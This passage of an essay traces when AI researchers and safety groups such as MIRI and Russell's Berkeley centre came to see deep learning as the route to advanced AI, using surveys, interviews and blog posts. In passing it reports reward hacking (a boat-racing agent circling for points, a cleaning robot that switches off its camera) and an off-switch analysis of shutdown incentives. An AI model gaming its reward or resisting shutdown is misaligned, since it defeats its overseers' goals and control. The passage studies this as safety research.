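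One early survey did ask about methods. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report the answers of 170 people out of 549 they contacted, a response rate of 31%. The respondents came from four groups:

- 43 of 88 participants (49%) in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI
- 72 of 111 participants (65%) in two conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford in December 2012
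- 26 of about 250 members (10%) of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence
- 29 of the 100 most-cited living authors in AI (29%)

The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as a system that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. It asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to developing one. Respondents could choose any number of the 17 options. The table shows 11 of them.

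| Option | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms discovered through neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% |
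| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

Neural networks ranked fourth of the 17 options but received only about 8% of all selections. The percentages for the options add up to about 474, so the average respondent selected between four and five. Integrated cognitive architectures, which combine components for memory, perception and reasoning in one design, were selected slightly more often than neural networks.

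The survey's list of options didn't include deep learning. "Artificial neural networks" also covers the small networks of the 1990s, and a respondent who favored deep learning might also have ticked faster hardware and large datasets, both of which AlexNet had needed. The published percentages don't show how many people ticked all three.

Müller and Bostrom's survey mostly records what people thought before deep learning's main successes. They sent their first invitations in November 2012, the month after the AlexNet result became public, and wrote to the most-cited authors in May 2013. A vision researcher could have heard about AlexNet by then, but most respondents weren't vision researchers, and the most-cited authors were older than the average academic.

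Two-thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted. This may matter less than it seems, because the four groups differed significantly on only one approach, whole brain emulation (copying the structure of a brain into a computer), which 46% of the general-intelligence researchers and none of the most-cited authors chose. But the most-cited group had only 29 people, so a gap of nearly 20 percentage points on neural networks could have gone undetected.

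Some answers also look careless. About 30 people ticked "no method will ever contribute", but only two ticked "never" on the next question, about when there would be a 10% chance of such a machine. Müller and Bostrom attached little importance to the particular options. They included the question partly to make people think about what human-level AI would require before estimating a date.

Even so, the survey is useful for judging the safety community, because Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute and wanted the results for his book *Superintelligence*. A safety researcher who read the survey in 2013 would have found neural networks among several leading candidates, with no sign of a consensus. Logic-based systems and algorithmic complexity theory, the mathematics behind some idealised models of general intelligence, each had only about half as much support as neural networks. A safety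 researcher who expected human-level AI to come from one of these was in a minority even then.

### What researchers told LessWrong

Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong contributor, began emailing AI researchers in 2011 to ask about the risks of AI. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 interviewees, 20 of whom gave complete estimates of when human-level AI would arrive. Their median date for a 50% chance was 2035. The question list in *Interview series on risks from AI* covers dates, self-improvement and danger, but not which method would lead to human-level AI, so the interviewees who mentioned neural networks did so unprompted.

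Donald Loveland was a retired specialist in automated theorem proving, a highly symbolic branch of AI. Before AlexNet, he said he had always expected the first AI smarter than people to simulate the human mind, for example with something like an advanced neural network. He also thought that machines able to replace humans fully would probably take more than a century, so he saw no need to hurry.

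In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Kruel asked how likely an AI was to improve itself to superhuman level within hours or days. Schmidhuber rated this as likely in the next few decades, mostly because some of his own group's work seemed "to be almost there". Although he was a neural network pioneer and co-inventor of the LSTM, his first example was the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change would help it reach its goals. Leo Pape, a postdoctoral researcher in the same group, expected human-level machines to take at least several hundred years.

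Schmidhuber's answer shows that someone could work on neural networks and still describe advanced AI in terms of proofs and utility functions, which critics of the safety community often treat as a sign that the community had lost touch with real AI research. His answer doesn't show that he doubted neural networks, because the question was about self-improvement, which Gödel machines are designed for.

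Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, came closer to describing what later happened. He gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and suggested that a sign it was near would be a machine that could learn a wide range of games from raw perception and transfer what it learned between them. In a blog post at the end of 2011, he also predicted that within eight years a system would have basic vision, movement and language, all essentially learned. He didn't name a method in either place, but DeepMind's Atari system, which appeared two years later, was a step towards the game-learning machine he had described.

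Other interviewees were cautious. Hector Levesque, who later criticised "cheap tricks" in AI, answered "No idea" when asked for a date in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*. Paul Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Arizona, said in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3* that sixty years of AI had shown that "generality is hard, specialization is easy". Someone who agreed with Cohen could see AlexNet as another impressive specialised system, whose victory was a good reason to use deep networks for labelling photographs but a weak reason to expect general intelligence.

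In the discussion around the interviews, LessWrong reader Steve Rayhawk suggested asking researchers whether they knew about Gödel machines and similar formal designs. He said that many AI practitioners probably thought in terms of machine learning systems, and that it would be "clearly silly" to imagine such systems improving themselves. He worried that these practitioners would dismiss the risk because they had the wrong kind of AI in mind. This is only one reader's comment, but it shows how someone could take advanced AI very seriously and still rule out machine learning as it then existed.

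### Interviews about deep learning's limits

By 2019, a question about deep learning made more sense to most experts. In 2019 and early 2020, a researcher interviewed 25 people about what might stop deep learning from producing human-level AI. Fifteen worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science, and the rest included philosophers, psychologists, mathematicians and neuroscientists.

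All 25 interviewees thought deep learning was useful, but together they named 40 limitations and disagreed about how serious these were. The more optimistic ones expected much of the progress to come from more data and computing power. They thought abilities such as planning might emerge as networks grew, and some found it plausible that researchers had already made all the fundamental discoveries. One said that existing techniques "would certainly work given evolutionary amounts of compute", presumably meaning roughly the computation that evolution needed to produce human brains.

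The pessimists thought that important ideas were missing, for example about how a system could form abstract concepts. They often started from the same facts as the optimists. If a network did well on new photographs similar to its training data, an optimist would take this as evidence that it generalises, while a pessimist would point out how similar the photographs were. One pessimist expected deep learning to make no real progress, because it suited well-defined tasks with plenty of labelled data and few important tasks were like that.

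The interviewer chose people for the variety of their arguments, so we can't use the number on each side to estimate what AI researchers in general believed. But the interviews are good evidence that experts who agreed deep learning was useful could still disagree about whether it would lead to human-level AI.

Most interviewees also gave probabilities instead of taking a firm position. Someone who thinks deep learning has a 30% chance of leading to human-level AI would answer "no" when asked whether it will, but might still think that making deep learning safe is urgent. Paul Christiano's 2016 case for planning around existing methods, for instance, did not require certainty that those methods would be enough.

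### Polls about scaling

Later polls asked about scaling, which means using existing methods with larger models, more data and more computing power. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed language-processing researchers about controversies in their field and asked them to guess how their colleagues would answer. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in language processing, given resources that could exist this century. Respondents had predicted that 47% would agree.

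The statement was about language rather than human-level AI, but a human-level AI could presumably handle the language tasks that people can. Anyone who thought that scaling alone would produce human-level AI should therefore have agreed with the statement, so probably no more than about 17% held that view.

Researchers guessed that support for scaling in their own field was 30 percentage points higher than it was, even though they talked to one another all the time. Unclear wording can't easily explain the gap, because it would have affected the answers and the guesses alike. If researchers can be this wrong about what their colleagues believe, a critic's or defender's memory of what "everyone" in AI thought in 2014 is weak evidence.

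More respondents to the same survey, a little over half, agreed with the weaker claim that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence. Many language researchers evidently thought that deep learning would contribute to human-level AI but that bigger versions of existing systems would not be enough.

Gururaja and colleagues found a similar division in their interviews that winter and the following spring. One researcher described scaling as a reliable way to get more useful behaviour but "actually a bad way to achieve our goals". A minority thought the newest models were doing something surprising, whereas earlier attempts at scaling had brought diminishing returns. Several interviewees worried about a "deep learning monoculture", and one complained that everybody converged on a single approach and abandoned the others, which could only be a complaint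 if deep learning had already become standard.

In March 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society for AI researchers, published a panel report on the future of the field. It included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. AAAI has long included researchers in planning and logic as well as machine learning, so a survey of people at companies that train large models might well have had different results.

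### Whether use came before expectation

The surveys strongly support the claim that many researchers adopted deep learning without expecting it to lead to human-level AI on its own. Deep learning became standard in language processing around spring 2016, and nearly everyone in the field used it by 2022. Only 17% agreed with the statement about scaling that year, so most of those who did not agree must have been using deep networks themselves. They still did not think scaling would be enough, at least six years after the method became standard in their field. The AAAI survey came about 11 years after deep learning became standard in computer vision and 12 years after it did in speech recognition, though the survey did not single out researchers from those fields.

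It is harder to show that researchers used deep learning before they came to see it as the most likely route to human-level AI, because none of these surveys asked whether they thought it was. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey could choose neural networks along with several rival approaches, so choosing them didn't mean thinking they were the most likely route. The questions about scaling could miss people who did think so. A researcher might be confident that the first human-level AI will be a neural network, but think that it will need two or three ideas that nobody has had yet. She would have to tell the AAAI that scaling current approaches won't work.

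The answers still put rough limits on the share of people who saw neural networks as the most likely route. Anyone who held this view in 2012 or 2013 should have ticked neural networks, so the share was probably no more than about 40%, though it could have been a little higher if some of them ticked the neuroscience option instead. By 2022, the share in language processing was probably above 17%, since few people would think that scaling is enough and also expect a different method to reach human-level AI first. It may have been more than half, if most of those who saw large models as significant steps towards general intelligence also thought that no other method was more promising.

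In mid-2013, most AI researchers probably did not expect deep learning to be the route to human-level AI, but by 2022 most may have. These surveys don't show more precisely when this changed. If accepting deep learning means believing that scaling current methods will be enough, most respondents had not accepted it by March 2025, so the lag from October 2012 is at least 12.4 years. That standard is too strict for a comparison with the safety community unless safety researchers have to meet it too.

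The samples differ as much as the questions. In 2012 and 2013 the respondents were mainly conference participants with an interest in general intelligence or philosophy, in 2022 they were language researchers, and in 2025 they came from across AI. Any apparent change in support for deep learning between these surveys may therefore only reflect who answered. No one has published surveys asking the same researchers the same question about method throughout this period. Müller and Bostrom hoped to repeat their survey, and a repeat in 2016 or 2017 would have been very useful here.

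The meaning of "current methods" also changes over time. In 2012, most AI researchers would have taken it to mean hand-designed features, statistical models and symbolic programs. Someone who said then that current methods would never produce human-level AI could have been right, even if deep learning later did. By early 2025, the phrase mostly meant large language models refined with human feedback and reinforcement learning. Someone who rejected current methods in both years may have changed their mind about neural networks in between.

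The AAAI survey also came before 2026, when AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. A respondent who thought in early 2025 that scaling was unlikely to work might answer differently now. But he could argue that developers have since changed how they train their models, so the systems of 2026 aren't just larger versions of the ones he doubted.

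## What safety researchers wrote and worked on from 2008 to 2018

Safety researchers did not enter contests, and there were too few of them for surveys to be very useful, so the evidence about them consists mainly of blog posts, research agendas and a few experiments. These documents come from three groups. MIRI did theoretical work outside universities. A few established academics, most prominently the textbook author Stuart Russell, took up AI safety around 2015. At about the same time, people trained in machine learning began applying its methods to safety.

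### Yudkowsky on neural networks in 2008

In his November 2008 blog post "Logical or Connectionist AI?", Yudkowsky refused to side with either approach ("connectionist" is an older word for AI based on neural networks). He wrote that classical symbolic AI would never amount to a general AI, not even on "a computer the size of the moon". So, at least in 2008, he did not expect hand-written logic to lead to human-level AI.

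He was about as critical of neural networks. He complained that people still marketed them as revolutionary after thirty years, and pointed out that they too had failed to produce real AI in that time, though he added that this alone proved nothing. He also mocked designers who were proud of not knowing how their networks worked.

When a network did work, he expected probability theory to explain why. He gave the example of a single unit that adds up its weighted inputs and applies an S-shaped function:

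p(class | cues) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁ + w₂ + …)))

If b is the logarithm of the odds before seeing any cues, and each w is the logarithm of how much more often a cue occurs in the class than outside it, the unit computes the same answer as naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. This equivalence is a poor guide to deep networks, whose middle layers detect features that nobody chose and that often have no obvious meaning.

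The post does praise one neural network, a robot controller whose builders had modelled it closely on biology and understood how it worked. A defender of Yudkowsky on LessWrong has argued that his main objection was always that networks were too opaque to trust with great power, and that he was wrong only about how soon they would succeed. That is partly right, but the remark about thirty years of failure is about performance, not safety.

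"Magical Categories", another post from 2008, mainly warns that a category learned from examples, such as "smile", may differ from the one its designers intended, which remains a reasonable worry about deep learning. The post also ridicules the idea of making a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves. In December 2017 AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs. AlphaZero also searched ahead, so it was not quite the program the post had ridiculed.

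These posts show that Yudkowsky had not accepted deep learning in 2008, but he did not rule it out. In a 2010 discussion, someone gave him a chance to say that the machine learning of the day could never lead to general AI. He did not say so, and instead criticized projects whose developers advertised them as general AI.

### MIRI's plans in 2013 and 2014

Open Philanthropy's transcript of a strategy meeting in October 2013, a year after the AlexNet result, helps explain why MIRI gave AlexNet so little attention. Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not handling the problem and that MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He had never had much hope of handing some AI project results thirty years later that would make its system safe. He thought the project would have to care about safety from the start, though it did not have to be MIRI's own. People who expect a safety-minded project to choose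 its own architecture have little reason to study the methods that are popular elsewhere, except to estimate how much time they have.

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, asked Yudkowsky to imagine that within 10 or 20 years Google used something like a neural network to build a visual system as good as the human visual cortex. He asked whether Yudkowsky would put that system in a safe AI. Yudkowsky said he would be "basically happy" to, if people understood the learning algorithm well and the system only described the world without making decisions, but he wasn't sure one could do much with it. He was more nervous about learned systems that chose actions, especially if those actions included changing the AI's own code.

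He then returned to the moon-sized computer and said that existing machine learning was mostly fine at its present level of power, but that he would be much more worried about the same algorithms on a computer that big. In 2008 he had said that symbolic AI would still fall short on such a machine. By 2013 he evidently thought that machine learning with enough computing power could become dangerous, though he did not say that anyone would reach human-level AI that way.

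Jacob Steinhardt, who was studying machine learning, argued at the same meeting that the more technical research people did, the later in an AI's development they could make it safe. Yudkowsky replied that people might salvage individual parts of a system that combined many AI methods, but probably could not make the whole system safe afterwards. Research on making ordinary neural networks safe would mostly be wasted if Yudkowsky was right, but was the obvious thing to work on if Steinhardt was. Contest results could not have settled their disagreement, because it was about what could be made safe.

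MIRI published its research programme in December 2014 as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. It covers how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Much of the first part is mathematics. One problem is how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove. Another is how an agent can trust a smarter successor whose actions it can't predict.

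The agenda does not predict that engineers will build advanced AI from logic. Soares and Fallenstein wanted theory to come before practice, and compared their work to Claude Shannon's 1950 description of how a computer could in principle play perfect chess, which came decades before any computer could beat the world champion. The agenda does discuss learning values from labelled examples, and the danger that the examples will fit several different goals. But it does not start from deep learning, even though it came out more than two years after AlexNet, when nearly every team in the ImageNet contest used deep networks.

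### Machine learning researchers take up safety

In June 2015 Steinhardt, by then a doctoral student at Stanford, published an essay called "Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems". He treated the two kinds of challenge as related. Engineers already had trouble with systems that were hard to understand or that met situations unlike their training data, and these problems could get worse as systems became more capable. Safety researchers could therefore start with existing machine learning, without knowing how a future superintelligence would be designed.

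A year later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) gave this approach its own research agenda. The paper came from researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, including Steinhardt and Paul Christiano. It defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design, and uses a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. A robot that earns reward whenever it sees no mess might switch off its own camera, an example of reward hacking. It might also knock over a vase because nobody told it to avoid vases, try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or clean a factory floor using habits it learned in an office. The fifth problem is how to supervise the robot when people have time to check only a little of its work.

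*Concrete Problems* assumes that AI systems will learn from data and rewards and will gradually gain more autonomy. It doesn't claim that deep learning will lead to human-level AI, and it says that accidents can be discussed productively without invoking extreme scenarios. This made the paper easier for mainstream researchers to accept, but it also makes it weak evidence of what its authors expected in the long run.

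Six months later OpenAI published a real case of reward hacking. Its researchers had used reinforcement learning to train a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. They had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished, but it scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

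In "Prosaic AI alignment", published in November 2016, Christiano argued that safety researchers should give priority to the possibility of "prosaic" AI, meaning a human-level system built without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought it plausible that a large neural network could match quick human judgement, and that adding memory, attention and reinforcement learning could produce the rest of human-level intelligence. He favoured this case partly because such a system could arrive soon and leave little time to prepare, and partly because researchers could already experiment on similar systems. He added that much of what they learned would probably still be useful if human-level AI did turn out to need fundamentally new ideas.

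Christiano's essay is the clearest document from those years that treats deep learning as a possible route to human-level AI and plans safety research around it. He argued that this possibility deserved attention, but he did not argue that it was the most likely one.

Christiano had changed direction. According to the 2013 transcript, he was then developing a probabilistic approach to mathematical logic that had come out of a MIRI workshop. He fits the machine learning group only loosely, because his training was in theoretical computer science. His change of direction shows that the safety community did not change only by recruiting new people.

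In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues), which trains a network to do something that people can recognise but find hard to define. A person watches two video clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second network learns to predict a reward for each moment. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards in the two clips, the estimated probability that the person prefers the first is

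P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Training adjusts the rewards to make the person's choices more probable, while the first network learns to earn as much of this reward as it can. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. On several other simulated robot tasks, training with about 700 comparisons nearly matched the results of training on the true reward. The results on Atari games were more mixed.

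These researchers now routinely used deep learning in safety work as well as studying it. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, November 2017) is another example. It tested two deep reinforcement learning systems in eight simple grid environments, each built around a safety problem such as interruption or side effects. The systems received a reward, but the researchers also kept a score for safe behaviour that was hidden from the systems. Neither system handled the problems satisfactorily.

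### Russell and the Berkeley centre

Russell was already one of the best-known figures in AI when he began working on safety. His background was in logic, probability and rational decision-making. In January 2015 he helped write a list of research priorities that accompanied an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology. Many mainstream researchers signed the letter. The list covers checking that software meets its specification, choosing the right specification, security and human control, and it favours no single method for building AI.

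*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, June 2016) is similarly neutral. It describes a game in which a person and a robot share a reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has to learn it from the person's actions. The definition doesn't specify whether the robot chooses its moves with a neural network, a planner or something else.

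The same four researchers applied the idea to an off-switch in November 2016. Suppose a robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U, which the robot doesn't know. It can act at once, which is worth E[U] on average, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait, in which case a rational person allows it only if U is positive. Waiting is worth

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

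so the robot never loses by leaving the person in control. If U is equally likely to be 4 or −2, for example, acting is worth 1 and waiting is worth 2. The result depends on the person choosing well and on the robot being uncertain, but not on the robot's architecture.

Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley in August 2016. Its first investigators included Pieter Abbeel, a leader in deep reinforcement learning, and Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern, who were known for work on automated reasoning and logic. So some of them used deep learning from the start, but the group had not agreed on it as the method.

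Russell did not expect deep learning to be enough for human-level AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he wrote that several conceptual breakthroughs were still needed, including in understanding language and in planning over long periods by combining small actions into larger ones. He also argued that the danger was serious and that work on it should begin immediately. So a researcher who took AI risk seriously early could still be late to see deep learning as the expected route to human-level AI.

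### MIRI from 2016 to 2018

In May 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda, this time about machine learning. Jessica Taylor, who led it, wrote that half the research team would spend most of its time on the new work for at least a year. The agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues), followed in July. It covers how to make a highly capable system safe if people build it with methods like those in use at the time.

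The agenda lists eight problems, several of which resemble those in *Concrete Problems*. One of the eight is how to make a system notice when its training examples fit more than one interpretation, and ask a person which is right. Another is how people can judge the work of a system that knows more than they do. A third is how to make a system pursue a goal moderately, without looking for the most extreme way of achieving it. MIRI studied these machine learning problems mostly on paper and trained few networks.

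Yudkowsky's name on the agenda shows that by mid-2016 he thought the machine learning route likely enough to plan for. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol that March, and one person recalls hearing from someone at MIRI that the match surprised Yudkowsky. This account is second-hand, but it fits the timing of the agenda. In October 2017 he wrote that AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned Go without human games, was evidence that AI could improve very suddenly.

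By spring 2017, most of the people assigned to the new agenda had left or gone on leave, and MIRI returned to its older questions while starting new projects that it kept private. Soares described the new projects in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, published in November 2018. One aim was to find a basis for AI that people could understand and direct from the start, instead of machine learning by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains neural networks. Soares wrote that MIRI did not want to return to classical symbolic AI either.

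Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had expressed nearly the same preference in 2013, but MIRI now named gradient descent as what it wanted to replace. Since MIRI was spending money on an alternative, it presumably expected other people to keep using gradient descent. By then it had probably come to see deep learning as the default route to advanced AI, though it did not consider that route safe.

### Whether safety researchers then relied too much on reinforcement learning

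Safety researchers who had caught up with deep learning soon faced criticism for being late again. Much of their work from 2016 to 2018 was about reinforcement learning, but the next big advance came from language models. In the LessWrong essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus argued that safety theorists had thought mostly about agents that pursue goals, along with oracles that answer questions and tools that carry out tasks. A model trained only to predict text is none of these, since it can imitate a goal-seeking character in one passage and a very different one in the next.

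Janus was right that safety researchers emphasized systems that pursue a reward. The boat, the backflipping robot and the grid environments all involve such a system, as do most of the examples in *Concrete Problems*. But safety researchers had good reason for this focus in 2016, because the most impressive AI system of the year, AlphaGo, chose actions, like the systems they worried about.

Safety researchers also changed direction fairly quickly. OpenAI released the first GPT language model in June 2018. Within 15 months, by September 2019, a team there, again including Christiano, had used human preferences to adjust its successor, GPT-2. The method later helped turn language models into chatbots such as ChatGPT, and developers have since increasingly used reinforcement learning to train models for reasoning and long tasks. The early work on rewards was therefore more useful than it looked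 when GPT-3 appeared in 2020, although theorists were slow to consider what a very capable text predictor would be like.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

The most detailed criticism of Yudkowsky's forecasts is Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, from 2022. Garfinkel, who takes AI risk seriously himself, argued that people should give Yudkowsky's near-certainty of catastrophe no more weight than the view of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. He collected examples of predictions he considered overconfident, and acknowledged in a heading that the examples were cherry-picked.

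The example most relevant to deep learning is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement whose AI becomes smart enough to rewrite its own code. When pressed on the size of the jump, he suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and "content", roughly what is now called data. Garfinkel wrote that Yudkowsky's picture reflected an approach to AI that was "closer to traditional programming than machine learning", but noted that Hanson had not foreseen deep learning either.

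Garfinkel is clearly right about computing power and data, which have been central to progress since AlexNet. Yudkowsky's arguments in the debate are harder to judge. One was that the design of a mind can't be very complicated, because a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte. The code that defines a modern neural network is indeed short, and deep learning's advocates could have made this part of the argument themselves. His mistake was to think that a short program would also need little computing power.

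Garfinkel also inferred Yudkowsky's view of AI methods from the debate, without examining what Yudkowsky had written about neural networks. Garfinkel did not ask whether mainstream AI researchers would have done better in 2008, so his post can show that Yudkowsky was wrong but not that he was slower than others to change his mind.

Garfinkel later wrote that he should have explained how he chose the examples. He had first planned to argue that a dramatic and overconfident belief guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage, but dropped this because he wasn't sure he could defend it. He also thought he should have defended his advice about deference properly or left it out. He still believed the record showed a bias towards dramatic predictions. One researcher had objected that people who enter a new field will end up with mixed records, because those with cleaner records had mostly made no big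 claims.

During MIRI's fundraiser at the end of 2025, a critic made a more specific accusation on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The critic wrote that in 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky still thought symbolic AI was more likely than deep learning to lead to general AI. If true, this would have put him years behind many machine learning researchers. Another user called the claim made up and quoted the 2008 post about the moon-sized computer. The critic insisted that Yudkowsky had said it in a Facebook group, and a third user asked to see the Facebook post.

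On 18 January 2026 the critic withdrew the account. After finding the old Facebook comments, from around 2016 to 2018, the critic wrote that the account had important details wrong and that readers should treat it as unreliable memory. The critic added the same correction to several other comments, which had given different dates for the conversation, 2015 or 2016 in one and around 2017 in another. In a 2023 LessWrong question, someone had given a more cautious version, in which deep learning had changed Yudkowsky's view somewhat but he still did not consider it the "royal road" to general AI. That person was less sure that Yudkowsky had preferred symbolic AI.

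None of these recollections can establish when Yudkowsky changed his mind. They show how a vague memory can become a definite claim, and his published statements from 2008 suggest the opposite about his view of symbolic AI. But the critic's other complaint still stands, because nobody in these discussions could find an explanation from Yudkowsky of when and why he changed his mind about neural networks.

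Yudkowsky's later remarks narrow the range a little. In a 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he credited Amodei with something like an advance prediction of how well the GPT models would do. But he was still not convinced that enlarging the same design to 300 trillion parameters would be enough to reach human-level performance. Asked whether he had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before it reached human level, he could think of none in particular. By April 2023, he plainly expected deep learning to lead to AI that surpassed humanity. In a TED talk that month, he guessed that this would happen after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers", the network design behind modern language models.

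### Whether the choice of architecture mattered to MIRI

In the same EA Forum exchange, MIRI employee Duncan Sabien gave a different defence. He stressed that he couldn't speak for Yudkowsky with authority, but said Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how people would build advanced AI. Sabien said the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning was never a "crux", meaning that the argument didn't depend on it. He compared the situation to a chess game against Stockfish, where a spectator can't predict the moves but can be confident of who will win. He added that deep learning made matters worse, because MIRI had argued that safety was hard even for a machine whose every part its builders understood.

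The critic replied that nobody could show from first principles that every possible kind of superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, so the argument must depend on assumptions about the technology. Another commenter similarly said that it is fairly easy to accept that any superintelligence would be hard to make safe, but that MIRI's book makes the much stronger claim that building one would almost certainly kill everyone. Evidence about how real systems behave could greatly affect the stronger claim even if it barely affects the weaker one.

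Sabien's defence holds for the general warning. MIRI had given that warning without assuming a particular architecture since at least 2012, and Russell gave one too while doubting that deep learning would be enough. But Sabien granted that some architectures might make it possible to control an AI reliably, and technical safety research is largely about that possibility. A group deciding whether to study logic or neural networks needs to know which of them future developers will use, unless it expects to build the AI itself or to persuade the builders to switch. MIRI hoped for something like that in 2013, so its early choice of research made sense given that hope, but it depended on safety-minded people getting to choose the architecture.

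### When each group accepted deep learning

For these groups, "used" can mean that a few researchers do safety work with deep networks, and "standard" can mean that most new safety research involves training or analysing them. The dates below are best estimates, with plausible ranges in brackets.

| Group | Used | Standard | Expected route |
|---|---|---|---|
| People trained in machine learning | late 2016 (mid-2015 to mid-2017) | mid-2017 (late 2016 to end of 2017) | 2017 (2015 to 2019) |
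| Russell and his academic allies | early 2017 (mid-2016 to end of 2017) | no clear date by end of 2018 | after 2019 for Russell; unclear for others |
| MIRI | mid-2016, as a subject of theory | not by end of 2018 | 2017 (late 2013 to end of 2018) |

The dates in the first row show when these people brought deep networks to safety research, which few of them had done full-time before. Many had used deep networks for other work well before 2016. Amodei, for example, worked on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu before joining Google.

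The dates in the last column are the least certain. In a November 2016 essay, Christiano argued for planning around deep learning but did not call it the most likely route. Amodei has said he wrote an internal document in 2017 arguing that progress depends mainly on scale. The earliest plausible date for MIRI is 2013, when Muehlhauser made a remark about a kluge of machine learning, and the latest is based on Soares's search for an alternative to gradient descent. Yudkowsky's date could be later than MIRI's, because his first clear statement cited here is his 2023 TED talk.

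## The lags compared on the same scale

A few studies have measured several AI fields with a single method, though apparently none has included the safety community. They are a useful check on the dates estimated so far, because differences in counting method can't explain a gap between two fields in the same study.

### Counts that cover several fields at once

Three researchers at Nesta, a British innovation foundation, made one of the broadest counts. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018), in *Deep learning, deep change?*, analysed about 134,000 papers on computer science and machine learning from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal or conference publishes them. They did not search for terms chosen in advance. An algorithm sorted the words in the abstracts into 28 groups that tend to occur together and gave each word a weight within its group.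 Two of the groups were plainly about deep learning, with entries such as "neural network" and "convolutional neural networks". For each abstract they calculated

score = sum of the weights of the group's words that appear in the abstract

and counted the paper as deep learning if its score for either group reached half the weight of that group's heaviest word. If the heaviest word weighed 0.4, for example, an abstract needed words adding up to 0.2.

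About 15,000 papers passed, or 11% of the total. Deep learning's share rose from 3% before 2012 to 15% afterwards. Nesta later found a fourfold rise since 2012, which is reasonably close to this fivefold one. The 15% is an average over several years of rapid growth, so it understates the share at the end of that period. Nesta's *Is AI eating software?*, a companion analysis by the same three people, put the share for 2017 alone at almost 20%.

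We can't use these percentages to work out when a field passed 50%, because they cover all of computer science, including subjects such as networking and cryptography, and depend heavily on how strict the test is. When Klinger and colleagues tried a stricter test, only 1,604 papers passed, about a tenth as many. Comparisons between categories are safer because the same test applies to each.

Those comparisons show that deep learning was spread very unevenly. In the companion analysis, ten categories contained a third of the papers but 94.5% of the deep learning papers, so deep learning made up about 26% of the papers in those categories and less than 1% in all the others. Its share was above 10% in 2016 and 2017 in vision, language and sound (which includes speech), but not in general AI. Nesta looked through the papers in that category and found more traditional, probabilistic and symbolic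 work, along with conceptual papers and papers on AI's effects on society.

The general AI category is only a rough stand-in for symbolic AI. Essays on AI and society lower its share of deep learning papers, while vision papers cross-listed under "artificial intelligence" raise it. Klinger and colleagues list general AI among the categories where deep learning papers are concentrated, but a large category can contain many such papers even if they make up a small share of it.

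Word counts give a similar picture with less detail. Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, found neural networks becoming more popular in the general AI category from the early 2010s, which is compatible with a share that was still low in 2017. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that topics typical of that category, many of them symbolic, lost ground while vision and language topics grew. This could have happened even if no logicians changed methods, because 94% of the AI papers in that study date from after 2012 and most newcomers may have worked on other topics.

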